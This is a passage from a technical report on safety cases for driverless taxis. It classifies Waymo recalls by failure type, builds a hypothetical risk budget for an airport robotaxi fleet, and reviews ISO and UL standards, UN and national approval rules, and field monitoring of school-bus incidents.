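The recall over manual traffic control, 26E087, is harder to classify. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* describes the collision, based on Waymo's filing. On 8 May 2026 a vehicle approached a junction where police were directing traffic by hand, and it stopped at the line when an officer signalled it to. Cross traffic then hid the officer. When the junction appeared clear, the vehicle moved off and collided with another vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished updating its software on 6 November.

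TecnoAndroid concludes that the system kept no memory of the gesture. That is plausible, but the sequence of events fits at least three designs:

- The requirement was to obey an officer's signal while it is visible. The vehicle did so, and the requirement was wrong, because a driver has to stay stopped until the officer releases the traffic.
- The requirement was to wait for release, but the tracking software lost the officer and deleted the instruction with him. The objective was right and the software failed to carry it out.
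- The software stored the instruction for a fixed time, and the obstruction lasted longer. Somebody had chosen a time limit where the rule should have depended on the officer.

The first and third designs have a wrong objective. The second is closer to non-linear behaviour, since a brief gap in the view of a familiar scene reversed the vehicle's decision. The second design also resembles the Uber crash in Tempe, where the software discarded an object's history whenever it relabelled the object. The commercial cars that Wang and colleagues tested remembered a stop sign until they had passed it. An officer's signal needs a different rule, because the officer can cancel it at any moment.

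The vehicle also appears to have made a second mistake. It moved off without being able to see behind a large obstruction at the junction, which could have hidden conflicting traffic. If "clear" meant only that the sensors detected no conflicting traffic, that definition was incomplete, whichever design caused the first mistake.

A single closed-course test could have exposed all three designs. In the test, an officer stops the vehicle, a truck passes between them, and the vehicle must stay where it is until the officer waves it on. If the pass criterion had required only that the vehicle obey visible signals and enter when it detected no traffic, the vehicle would have passed. The recall therefore probably belongs under wrong objectives, though this classification is less certain than that of the flood recall.

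### When the test contains the same mistake

Suppose a developer believes slowing to 15 mph is the right response to a flooded lane. The planner learns to do this, and the testers record a pass whenever it does. The vehicle passes in all 10,000 simulated floods. By the rule of three, the failure rate is then below 0.03% with 95% confidence.

That figure is the rate at which the vehicle breaks the criterion. The rate of harm has two parts:

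P(harm) = P(harm and test failed) + P(harm and test passed)

More tests can push the first part towards zero, but they have no effect on the second. If 5% of the simulated floods are too deep to cross, the vehicle has driven into deep water 500 times and passed the test each time. Another 10,000 tests would add about 500 such passes and make the safety case look stronger.

Driving on public roads does not remove the problem if engineers search the logs with the same criterion. A vehicle that slows for water on the road and gets through it will not appear in a list of failures. Crashes and stranded vehicles will appear because people outside the company notice them regardless of the criterion, but by then the mistake has already put somebody at risk.

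Shared data can introduce the same mistake into both a planner and its tests. If a planner imitates human drivers and the testers score it by its distance from human paths, copying the drivers' speeding improves both its training and test results. A learned validation layer has the same weakness if its developers trained it on the same judgements as the planner.

### Formal driving rules

Developers can write part of the objective as mathematics instead of having the system learn it from training data. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and automated driving systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in 2017. RSS defines conditions that a computer can check for principles such as keeping a safe distance, not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is limited.

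For a car following another in the same lane, RSS requires a gap of at least

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

Here v₁ is the speed of the following car and v₂ is the speed of the car ahead. The first two terms are the distance the following car covers during its reaction time ρ if it is accelerating at a. The third is its braking distance at a deceleration of at least b. The last is the braking distance of the car ahead if it brakes at B, the hardest braking the rule assumes possible.

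At 20 m/s for both cars, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the gap is

10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 metres

Under the rules proposed by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a car that gets too close to the one ahead must brake in a prescribed way. They proved that a car obeying all the rules will not cause a collision, under the rules' own definition of causing one, and that no collisions would happen if everybody obeyed them. Drivers who break the rules can still hit a car that obeys them.

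The proof depends on the values it assumes. If worn tyres limit the following car's braking to 3 m/s², it needs a gap of about 59 metres, so the 40-metre gap is unsafe even though the vehicle has followed its rule perfectly. The car ahead might also hit a wall and decelerate much faster than the assumed 8 m/s². Larger safety margins reduce these risks, but on a busy road other drivers will keep moving into the gap. RSS also assumes that perception reports the right objects, positions and speeds.

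The distance rule would not have kept Waymo's vehicle out of the flood, because it concerns other road users, not water. The principle on limited visibility is more relevant to the collision at the manually controlled junction. It requires a vehicle to allow for traffic that might emerge from a hidden area, under reasonable assumptions about that traffic. One such assumption could be that hidden drivers will stop at a red light, but this would be wrong if an officer is waving them through. A formal check would therefore have needed input showing that the officer had taken over from the signals.

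Andrea Censi and colleagues at the automated driving company nuTonomy proposed *rulebooks* in 2019 to deal with conflicts between rules. Each rule measures how badly a planned path violates it, and a ranking determines which rules take precedence. Developers can leave two rules unranked against each other if neither clearly matters more.

A planner that adds up penalties can accept a serious violation to avoid enough minor ones. If disobeying an officer carries a penalty of 50 and each second of waiting adds 0.5, a vehicle that expects to wait more than 100 seconds gets a lower total by driving off. A planner that ranks its rules will not violate a higher rule for any gain on a lower one, so if obeying the officer ranks above avoiding delay, no wait is long enough to justify driving off. This guarantee assumes that the planner finds the best-ranked path and that the rules measure the right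 things.

Strictly ranking rules works poorly when the vehicle is uncertain. Suppose the rule against entering closed lanes ranks above the rule against delay. Almost any lane has some tiny probability of being closed, perhaps 0.1%, so the vehicle would always stay where it is. Developers can make it ignore probabilities below 1%, but they also set that threshold by hand and must justify it as carefully as a weight in a cost function.

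Formal rules are still worth having because an outsider can read a rule such as "obey the officer over the traffic light" and object to it, which is hardly possible with a network's parameters. But proving that a planner follows the rules is useful only after people who know the situation have agreed that the rules are right.

### Evidence for this class

Before testing begins, developers should ask people who work on the road to review the vehicle's required behaviour. Firefighters know how much room a fire engine needs, and road workers know which closures drivers misread. Developers should show them short descriptions of situations and the intended response to each, then record every objection and what they did about it. Reviewers should not see the planner's costs or test results first, because these could make an existing choice seem natural.

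The Waymo incident during a traffic break on Interstate 280 in November is an example of what such a review could catch. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that the officers were clearing debris from the road. According to Rivers, the Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder to get past them. A rule to overtake slow vehicles when there is room could produce this kind of behavior, although the actual cause is not public. A patrol officer reading that rule would probably ask about traffic breaks at once. The highway patrol said it had not communicated with Waymo about the incident, so developers should not count on receiving such advice without asking, even after a failure.

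Reviewers will sometimes disagree. A fire crew may want a vehicle at a red light to enter the junction to let a fire engine through, while police may prefer it to stay behind the line. The safety case then has to record which behaviour the developer chose, for which city, and why.

Tests of rule conflicts should be based on the review. Twelve rules make 66 pairs, few enough for people to check each one and discard those that cannot conflict. Hogan raises two of the cases below, the person who may not be a police officer and the detour onto a freeway.

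| Conflict | What the reviewers have to settle |
|---|---|
| A person waves the vehicle through a red light | What shows that this person has authority, and what to do if it is unclear |
| An officer's detour leads onto a freeway where the vehicle may not drive | Whether to refuse, and where to wait for help |
| A siren sounds behind a vehicle that is first in line at a red light | Whether it may cross the stop line, and how far |
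| Water covers the lane and fast traffic follows | Where the vehicle can stop with the least danger |

Testers can also measure a planner's trade-offs, even if the planner is a network with no readable costs. They can gradually hide the cones of a simulated lane closure and record when the vehicle starts to enter the lane. If it does so once the probability of a closure falls below 0.4, it is treating entering a closed lane as 2.5 times as bad as waiting. Road workers can judge that ratio without knowing about neural networks. If an end-to-end network reports no probability, testers can use estimates from people shown the same scenes.

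Someone who did not design the training objective should write the pass criteria before seeing any results. The criteria should describe outcomes on the road. "Stays behind the line until the officer releases it" is a better criterion than "responds correctly to detected gestures", which depends on what the software detected and what its designers considered correct.

These criteria lose some of their value if developers later use them for training. A planner rewarded for staying behind the line until an officer waves may learn to keep waiting even after the officer has left and the traffic lights are working again. It would still pass the original test, so the reviewers would have to write a new one in which the officer walks away.

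## How a safety case assigns evidence to each class

Each class of failure needs its own evidence, and the developer still has to argue that the results together make the vehicle acceptably safe. This section illustrates that argument with a hypothetical service of 200 driverless taxis running between a city centre and its airport, mostly on a freeway with a 65 mph limit. Each taxi covers 500 km a day, so the fleet covers 100,000 km a day.

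### The top claim

The company claims that the service causes less than one severe event per 100 million km on listed freeway sections in weather without snow or ice. A severe event is a death or life-threatening injury to a passenger or someone outside the vehicle. The fleet takes 1,000 days, or about two years and nine months, to cover that distance, so the company is claiming an average of less than one severe event in that time.

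Poor driving decisions are only one source of such events. HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) also lists harm to passengers from hard braking, a door mechanism, a fire or an assault on board. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) includes a claim structure for a personal transport service and covers the vehicle's development, manufacturing, operation, maintenance and decommissioning. During maintenance, a workshop could refit a camera two degrees out of line and invalidate every test of the perception software. The safety case therefore needs branches for hardware, passengers and maintenance as well as for driving behaviour.

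The stop sign example in the first section divided its claim by component. Dividing by problem class is more useful for the driving behaviour of a whole service, because each branch then needs one kind of evidence. A further branch covers ordinary performance, such as detecting cars in daylight. The company can support this branch with a test on recordings kept out of training.

### Five sub-claims and their defeaters

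| Class | Claim | Evidence before launch | What that evidence cannot show | Safeguard while driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-linear behaviour | No small change in a familiar scene hides a stationary obstacle for more than 2.3 seconds | Searches for the most damaging change; continuous video with the tracker running | That no worse change exists | A second type of sensor with its own braking check |
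| Unknown environment | The vehicle slows down for, or keeps clear of, anything it cannot identify | Open-ended drives; secret test objects; a hazard list by outsiders | How the vehicle handles things that no tester would think of | Lower speed when sensors disagree or their range shrinks |
| Changed infrastructure | The vehicle stays out of closed lanes, whether or not the map lists them | Tests on later dates and in other districts; drives with an old map | How it handles layouts that crews adopt after the tests | A detour for the whole fleet once one vehicle reports a closure |
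| Rare event | The listed events together cause at most 0.2 severe events per 100 million km | Weighted simulation; staged sequences; a fleet exercise | How often the events will happen in future | Weather limits; a cap on vehicles per remote worker |
| Wrong objective | The behaviour that passes the tests is the behaviour that road users need | Review by patrol officers and road crews; tests of rule conflicts | Whether the reviewers overlooked a situation | A hotline through which police can have vehicles stopped or moved |

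The 2.3 seconds come from the earlier calculation for a car approaching a stationary vehicle, with the same braking but a speed of 65 mph and a detection distance of 150 metres. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that a developer can use the results of such an analysis as evidence in the safety case.

A *defeater* is a reason a claim may be false despite the evidence for it. The company should write down at least one for every branch, with a way to check it.

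For non-linear behaviour, the obvious defeater is a condition that disables both sensors at once. Spray from a lorry, for example, can blur the camera image and scatter the lidar's laser pulses. Testers can check for this by replaying recordings made in spray and counting how often both sensors lose the same object. If they alter only the camera images, the lidar will appear more dependable than it is.

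The claim about unknown environments fails if the system does not detect that it has misidentified an object. Suppose the network labels a grey mattress as exhaust fumes with high confidence. The sensors agree, the vehicle does not slow down, and the safeguard in the table never activates. The secret test objects should therefore include some that resemble harmless things.

For changed infrastructure, the test closures may be too similar. If two contractors set up nearly all of them and space their cones the same way, the results are weak evidence of how the system will handle a third contractor's closures.

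The branch for rare events fails if events in the catalogue coincide, because each has its own frequency and test. A storm can flood a lane, cut the power and cause several crashes within an hour. Testers can include a storm in the fleet exercise to find out whether the remote staff can cope.

For wrong objectives, the defeater in the safety case is a mistaken belief that developers and reviewers share. Neither group can find it through more rigorous testing, so the company has to keep asking people with different experience, such as tow-truck drivers.

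Most of the safeguards in the table end by slowing or stopping the vehicle. That can be dangerous on a freeway, as the crash behind the stopped Waymo on US Route 101 showed. The safety case must therefore also claim that the vehicle can reach a shoulder or an exit from any point on its route. Without that claim, a single stretch of road without a shoulder would weaken several branches of the safety case.

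### A risk budget

The company can now divide the permitted risk among the branches. Dividing each branch's share by its number of encounters gives the highest acceptable probability of severe harm per encounter. The rule of three then gives the number of independent encounters without severe harm needed to support that limit with 95% confidence. All the numbers here are illustrative.

| Branch | Severe events allowed per 100 million km | Encounters per 100 million km | Highest acceptable probability per encounter | Clean encounters needed |
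|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-linear behaviour | 0.15 | 100,000 familiar obstacles in the lane | 1.5 in a million | 2 million |
| Unknown environment | 0.30 | 1,000 novel encounters | 3 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Changed infrastructure | 0.20 | 10,000 unmapped closures | 2 in 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Rare events | 0.20 | 20 listed events | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| Faults and all other causes | 0.10 | – | – | – |
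| Harm caused by the safeguards | 0.05 | 5,000 needless emergency stops | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | | | |

Rare events need the fewest trials because the vehicles seldom meet them. The 300 trials have to reflect how often each listed event occurs.

Two million approaches to familiar obstacles would be too many to stage, but the company can split the task between two sensors. It needs to show that the main detector loses an obstacle for too long in fewer than one approach in 1,000, and that the second sensor also fails in fewer than one in 1,000 of the approaches where the main detector does. Both would then fail in at most one approach in a million. Showing each rate takes 3,000 approaches without a failure. To test the second sensor, testers must use approaches in which the main detector has already lost the obstacle, preferably for natural reasons such as spray.

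For closures, the company can count entries into closed lanes instead of cases of severe harm. If one entry in 100 ends in severe harm, the vehicles may enter up to 0.2% of closures. Driving through 1,500 different closures without an entry would support that figure. If trained drivers visit ten closures a night, this would take 150 nights.

The risk budget needs a separate line for collisions caused by the safeguards. If the braking check stops a vehicle without cause once every 20,000 km, that is 5,000 stops per 100 million km. If one in 100,000 of these stops causes a severe rear-end collision, the rate is 0.05 severe collisions per 100 million km. A more sensitive check would catch more obstacles, but it would also brake without cause more often and soon exceed this allowance.

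Koopman and Widen report that UL 4600 highly recommends adding up the risk of the whole vehicle in this way. But a total can hide where the risk falls. In their example, 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported happened around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with many emergency calls, and a city-wide average would conceal that concentration. In the freeway service, nearly all the risk at closures would fall on road crews, and the total would stay within the budget even if their risk doubled and the risk to passengers fell by the same amount. The company should set a separate limit for the risk to road crews.

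A driving system can also use a budget to guide its decisions during a trip. In *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems*, the system adapts its decisions to the situation so that the whole vehicle stays within numerical safety requirements. For example, a taxi could drive more slowly on a windy night, when debris is more common, than on a calm morning. To do this, the vehicle would need a reliable estimate of its own risk at each moment.

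### Ten thousand surprises

The row for unknown environments allows 0.3 severe events per 100 million km. If novel encounters occur once per 100,000 km, a figure the company could base on a Good–Turing estimate, there are 1,000 of them in that distance, so at most 3 in 10,000 may end in severe harm:

0.3 / 1,000 = 0.0003

3 / 0.0003 = 10,000 encounters

10,000 × 100,000 km = 1 billion km

The fleet would need 27 years to drive a billion kilometres, and one severe event in that time would raise the requirement to about 1.6 billion kilometres. The software would also have to stay the same throughout, because further training of a network makes earlier validations obsolete (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024, *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*).

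Staging 10,000 surprises on a closed course would not solve the problem. People would run out of ideas long before that, and the later objects would be variations on the earlier ones. The company can instead divide the probability into three parts:

P(severe harm) = P(mishandled) × P(safeguard fails, if mishandled) × P(severe, if both fail)

Suppose the vehicle handles 300 secret test objects without a failure, which puts the first factor below 1%. Testers then make the main system miss an object in 30 further runs, and the independent braking check works every time, so the second factor is below 10%. If 30% of the remaining collisions would be severe, the product is

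0.01 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0003

which exactly meets the limit. It took 330 staged runs instead of a billion kilometres.

This result is fragile. The 30% is an assumption about collision speeds. Each of the two bounds has 95% confidence, so the company can claim only 90% confidence that both hold. The main weakness is the assumption that the secret objects are typical of what the road will produce. If real surprises are three times as hard to handle, the class causes 0.9 severe events per 100 million km and uses almost the whole budget.

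The company can guard against that error by restricting operation. It might keep the taxis off the freeway during storms and allow only sections that a vehicle with a trained driver has checked within the past hour. If that cuts novel encounters to one per 300,000 km, the class is back at 0.3, even if those encounters are three times as hard as the test objects. A lower speed would also help, since a car at 75 km/h has about half the kinetic energy of one at 105 km/h. However, a slow taxi creates a new hazard for the traffic behind it.

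Testing alone therefore cannot support the claim about unknown environments at this target. The company needs safeguards that do not depend on recognising the object, and a restricted service to start with. It can relax the restrictions as the fleet's record of novel encounters grows.

### Why a wrong objective has no budget line

The budget has no row for wrong objectives, because they have no natural failure rate. A detector that misses one obstacle in 1,000 will miss roughly one in the next 1,000 if conditions stay the same. But a rule that makes the vehicle slow down for deep water but not stop is wrong every time the water is deep, in every vehicle, from the first day.

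An estimate of the probability that one of the company's rules is wrong would describe the company's own knowledge, because it cannot sample rules from a population and count the bad ones, as it can with a car's approaches to stationary vehicles. A figure such as "2% of our rules are wrong" would also be of little use unless the company knew which rules they were.

A safety case can calculate how much harm a wrong rule would cause. Suppose vehicles meet a flooded lane once in 5 million km and 5% of these floods are too deep to cross. If every entry into deep water ended in severe harm, a rule that let vehicles drive through would cause one severe event per 100 million km and use up the entire risk budget. Reviewers can use this calculation to decide which rules to check first. A rule about deep water or officers in the road comes before a rule about where to wait for passengers, even if both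 seem equally likely to be wrong.

The company should treat this branch as a condition for launch, so the service does not start until the reviewers have approved the behaviour for every situation on the list and settled their objections. A very low estimated risk elsewhere cannot compensate for an open objection from the highway patrol.

### What the standards require

Four documents are most relevant to such a safety case. ISO 21448:2022 (SOTIF) covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough. ISO/PAS 8800:2024 covers the safety requirements, datasets, testing and operation of AI components in road vehicles of any automation level. ISO/TS 5083:2025 gives guidance on the design, verification and validation of level 3 and 4 systems. UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in March 2023, covers the safety case for the whole vehicle. None is legally binding unless a regulator or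 a contract requires it.

None of the four uses the five classes, but each class has some counterpart.

ISO/PAS 8800 addresses **non-linear behaviour** most directly. Developers must derive safety requirements for the AI component itself, which can include robustness to small changes in its input, and produce evidence that the component meets them. The size of the changes to test depends on the application, and the developer must justify the choice.

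ISO 21448 deals most directly with **unknown environments**. Besides the exploration described earlier, it requires developers to set acceptance criteria during hazard analysis (clause 6) and evaluate the remaining risk before release (clause 12). If the risk exceeds the criteria at any stage, they must modify the system (clause 8). In the freeway example, the 0.3 would be part of an acceptance criterion, and the developer would have to supply it, as Burton and McDermid's criticism of the standard implies.

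**Changed infrastructure** falls mainly under the parts on data and operation. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers have to specify, check and maintain datasets, and ISO/TS 5083 includes activities after deployment. In November 2024, Ullrich and colleagues complained that automotive standards lagged behind general AI standards in dealing with data. ISO/PAS 8800 appeared a month later, so the complaint now applies less to the standards than to how thoroughly companies follow them.

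If a **rare event** is on the developer's list, it is a known scenario under ISO 21448, and the developer must test it. UL 4600 adds long lists of prompts, which are topics the safety case has to consider, so that developers think about exceptional conditions. Koopman and Widen note that UL 4600 also counts damage to property and the environment and harm to animals as losses. A fleet that blocks a city's junctions without touching anybody fits this wider definition better than it fits ISO 26262's definition of harm, but still not perfectly.

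**Wrong objectives** are closest to what ISO 21448 calls an insufficiency of specification. Czarnecki and Kuwajima give the example of developers specifying an inadequate braking level. A standard can require someone to look for such mistakes, but it cannot define the right behaviour for a taxi behind a line of patrol cars.

ISO/TS 5083 may have the least influence on the vehicles now in service. The catalogue entry from BSI, the British standards body, *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems. Design, verification and validation* (2025), gives its British publication date as 31 May 2025 and lists it as current. Its scope, also published by BSI, exempts every system that was in operation or under development before the document was published. That probably includes the main robotaxi systems on American roads, though their developers can still follow it voluntarily.

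### Approval rules in late 2026

The UN's vehicle regulation forum, WP.29, adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two texts that share a technical core, and both require a safety case. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), written shortly before adoption, explains how the texts differ legally.

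UN Regulation No. 185 comes under the 1958 Agreement, whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. It was not yet in force at the end of November 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. It will therefore probably enter into force at the end of January 2027, not in July 2026 as UN News (2026) had suggested.

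Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under the 1998 Agreement, which the United States, China and Canada have joined. The regulation has no direct legal force. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is expected to start incorporating all or part of it into national law, or to tell WP.29 in writing why it cannot.

Both texts require the manufacturer to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. An approval authority or an appointed assessor reviews the claims, arguments and evidence. According to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told WP.29 that the rules rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. This lets manufacturers fit the evidence to each class,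 but leaves open how much is enough. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to make such rules more concrete: prescribing metrics and checklists, or defining "safety" and "risk" more precisely. More precise definitions would suit the five classes better, because a single checklist would be too short for some and irrelevant to others.

#### The European Union and the United Kingdom

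The EU has had binding rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. According to a recital published on EUR-Lex, manufacturers must supplement the required tests with documentation showing that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks, which is in substance a safety case. The rules limit each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year, so the 200 airport taxis would be allowed.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) sets out the conditions for lifting this limit, starting with automated valet parking. Such a narrow task is much easier to regulate. The vehicle may not exceed 30 km/h, and the regulation lists where testers must place an obstacle, such as behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp. However, the manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object" used in the tests. If it chooses an object that is too large, the vehicle's design can contain the same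 mistake and still pass every test. The approval authority has a chance to notice the mistake because it sets the pass criteria and can require further scenarios.

In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the safety standard at that of careful and competent human drivers and leaves much of the authorisation procedure to later regulations. In 2025, the government announced plans to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

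#### The United States and China

No federal rule in the United States requires a safety case. NHTSA last issued guidance on automated driving in 2017 and is preparing a replacement, as it announced in *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*. The regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs lists the safety case as a possible chapter. The guidance will be voluntary, and the comment period runs until 31 July 2027. NHTSA has also dropped AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

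The federal government may still tighten the rules. In a letter quoted by Holland & Knight (2026), Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy calls for mandatory safety management systems and federal authority to override state laws. Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* describes a three-year, $5 million consortium meant to develop performance standards. For now, a company whose vehicles meet existing federal standards could open the airport service without a federal review of its safety case.

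States have more control over whether a service may start. California's DMV issues permits and can restrict them, as its freeway ban on Waymo shows. In April 2025 it proposed that manufacturers submit a safety case with their applications. A federal law of the kind Duffy wants could limit such powers. That would leave a gap if the federal government required only a management system, because a company can have good procedures and still lack evidence on how its vehicles handle closed lanes.

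In January 2026, China's representative told the UN working group that China's regulation builds on the draft global text and adds more detailed provisions. China is therefore likely to require a safety case, although the UN text does not oblige it to.

#### Do the rules name the failure types?

None of these rules uses the five classes. The UN texts distinguish nominal, critical and failure situations, according to the summary of the official guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). All five classes can occur in a nominal situation, such as a clear freeway with one lane coned off. In *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick calls the regulation technology-neutral, which helps explain why it does not single out problems with learned components.

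Some details match the classes more closely. NHTSA's list of possible chapters includes work zones, which belong to the class of changed infrastructure. In the UN group, Japan has proposed discussing whether end-to-end systems need separate requirements, because their decisions are hard to trace. The Netherlands has suggested regulating AI through the company's processes instead, partly to avoid a new approval for every model update. That would save a great deal of work, but it is hard to reconcile with Ullrich and colleagues' warning that further training invalidates earlier evidence.

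Regulators will audit whether a manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. This is a good check for rare events and changed infrastructure, but a weak one for unknown environments, which by definition contain things the developer did not foresee and an auditor may not foresee either. The UK has also pointed out that Regulation No. 185 has no provisions for assessing some of its requirements. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* rightly calls the rules a beginning and not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

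### Confirmation bias and invented numbers

The writer of a safety case tries to show that the system is safe. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that this invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. She thought engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

In 2006 a British military surveillance aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died, although the aircraft had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the case had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the document as paperwork. A robotaxi company with millions of uneventful kilometres could easily make the same mistake.

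Invented numbers are the other danger, and the risk budget above contains several. It assumed that one in 100 entries into a closed lane ends in severe harm. Waymo reported 11 entries without an injury before its second freeway recall. Even if these were independent, which they were not, they would show only that the share ending in severe harm is below about 24%. At 24%, the company would need 36,000 closures without an entry instead of 1,500. The finished table would not mark the 1-in-100 figure as a guess, yet it gives the number of severe events allowed to two decimal places.

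Errors in the guesses also multiply. If three factors are each guessed at half their true value, the estimated risk is an eighth of the true risk. A developer under pressure to launch can arrive at such an estimate without falsifying anything, by choosing the more favourable of two plausible values for each factor.

Defenders of safety cases have three main replies.

**Independent assessment** means that people who gain nothing from the launch review the evidence. UL 4600 requires it, and so will the UN rules once they apply. *Assessing a Safety Case* (2026) proposes judging how well the evidence and the procedures behind it support each claim. This is better than forming an overall impression, because a strong simulation result for the planner then cannot hide weak evidence on closures. Assessors still depend on what the developer shows them, so they should be able to choose some of the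 test scenes and read test results that the company left out of the case.

**Explicit doubts** address the bias more directly. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's approach, Assurance 2.0, makes the search for doubts, which it calls defeaters, part of writing the case. The developer records each one and either resolves it with evidence or accepts it openly as a remaining risk. For the airport service, "both sensors may fail in spray" would stay in the document until somebody tested it. The budget could also give a source and a plausible range for every figure. The guess about closed lanes would then read "1%, assumed; the record supports only less than 24%". A company may still write down only the doubts it can answer, so the assessors should add their own.

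**Indicators tied to claims** can show from events on the road that a claim is wrong. The budget assumes one novel encounter per 100,000 km, which for this fleet means about 30 a month, with chance variation of five or six. If the company counts 60 in a month, the assumption has failed, and the calculation for unknown environments is no longer valid. This indicator can reveal a problem long before the injury record does, because the fleet would take 1,000 days to cover the distance in which the company expects at most one severe event.

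Indicators need validation too. The European Commission tested two simple ones on recordings of American drivers that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time left before a collision scored 0.832. Given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, the indicators would rank the crash as more dangerous about 88% and 83% of the time, respectively, compared with 50% for guessing. These results are useful for rear-end crashes, but neither indicator would react to a taxi driving between cones into an empty closed lane. A claim about lane closures needs its own indicator, such as the distance at which the vehicle first detects each closure.

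Calls from patrol officers and road crews are probably the best available indicator that a vehicle has the wrong objective, because the callers judge it by what they need rather than by the criteria it was built to meet.

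## Failures found after deployment

Developers can check some assumptions in a safety case only once the vehicles are in service. They do this through *field monitoring*, the systematic collection of evidence from those vehicles. Field monitoring reveals situations that developers did not know about. Once they have a recording of a piano on the road, for example, they can specify a response and test it. Monitoring also shows whether the frequencies they assumed before launch were right, as with the airport service's monthly count of novel encounters.

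Even a few encounters can be informative for rarer events. At the assumed rate of one flooded lane in 5 million km, the airport fleet should encounter about two in 100 days. If it encounters six, the assumption is probably wrong, since the chance of six or more would be below 2% if the true average were two. The company should then triple the flood risk in its budget, unless those 100 days fell in the wet season.

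Clause 13 of ISO 21448 requires the developer to monitor the system after release. The developer must define the monitoring process before release, then look for hazards and triggering conditions that the earlier analysis missed, and for changes in traffic or law that undermine the analysis's assumptions. If it finds any, it must reassess the risk and decide how to respond.

### Safety performance indicators

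UL 4600 calls indicators tied to claims *safety performance indicators*. Each combines a measurement with a threshold, and breaching that threshold puts the claim in doubt even if nobody has been hurt.

Take the claim that a vehicle stops for a school bus with flashing red lights and stays there until the bus switches them off. Every American state requires drivers to do this. Possible indicators, with invented thresholds, are:

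| Measurement | Threshold | What a breach would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle passes a bus with active signals | 1 in 10,000 encounters | The claim is false |
| Vehicle starts to move, then stops again | 1 in 1,000 encounters | The planner's decision to wait is unstable |
| Vehicle detects the signals from less than 41 metres away at 35 mph | 1 in 100 encounters | It may have to brake harder than 3 m/s² |
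| Remote worker answers a question about a bus wrongly | 1 in 1,000 answers | The human safeguard is unreliable |

As with lane closures, the vehicles' own records omit any school bus they fail to recognise, so developers need an outside record for comparison, such as video from cameras mounted on the buses.

### What companies have to report

NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, they have five days to report a crash that kills somebody, sends somebody to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a pedestrian or cyclist. They report less serious crashes monthly if the property damage exceeds $1,000.

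The order does not cover a vehicle that breaks the law without hitting anything, which can affect how soon NHTSA investigates. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo vehicle struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation within a week, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). When another Waymo vehicle drove around a school bus in Atlanta without touching anyone, the agency opened an investigation 25 days later, after a media report. The order also does not collect the number of miles or encounters, so its data give counts of crashes but not rates.

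NHTSA can request information that its reporting order does not cover, but it has to suspect a problem first. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to supply video of school-bus incidents, including those not reportable under the order, and to state how often each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus.

### Stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the Atlanta incident of 22 September 2025. A Waymo vehicle approached a stopped school bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove across the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and along the other side past the extended stop arm. Because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA considered earlier incidents of the same kind likely.

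Through its own monitoring, Waymo identified an event on the same date, possibly the same one. In October its engineers investigated a rising rate of such events and found a cause, which the company later described in its recall report to NHTSA. Waymo's vehicles are designed to avoid impeding "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. A software release of 20 August had changed how they predict what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a vehicle waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the waiting vehicle drove on.

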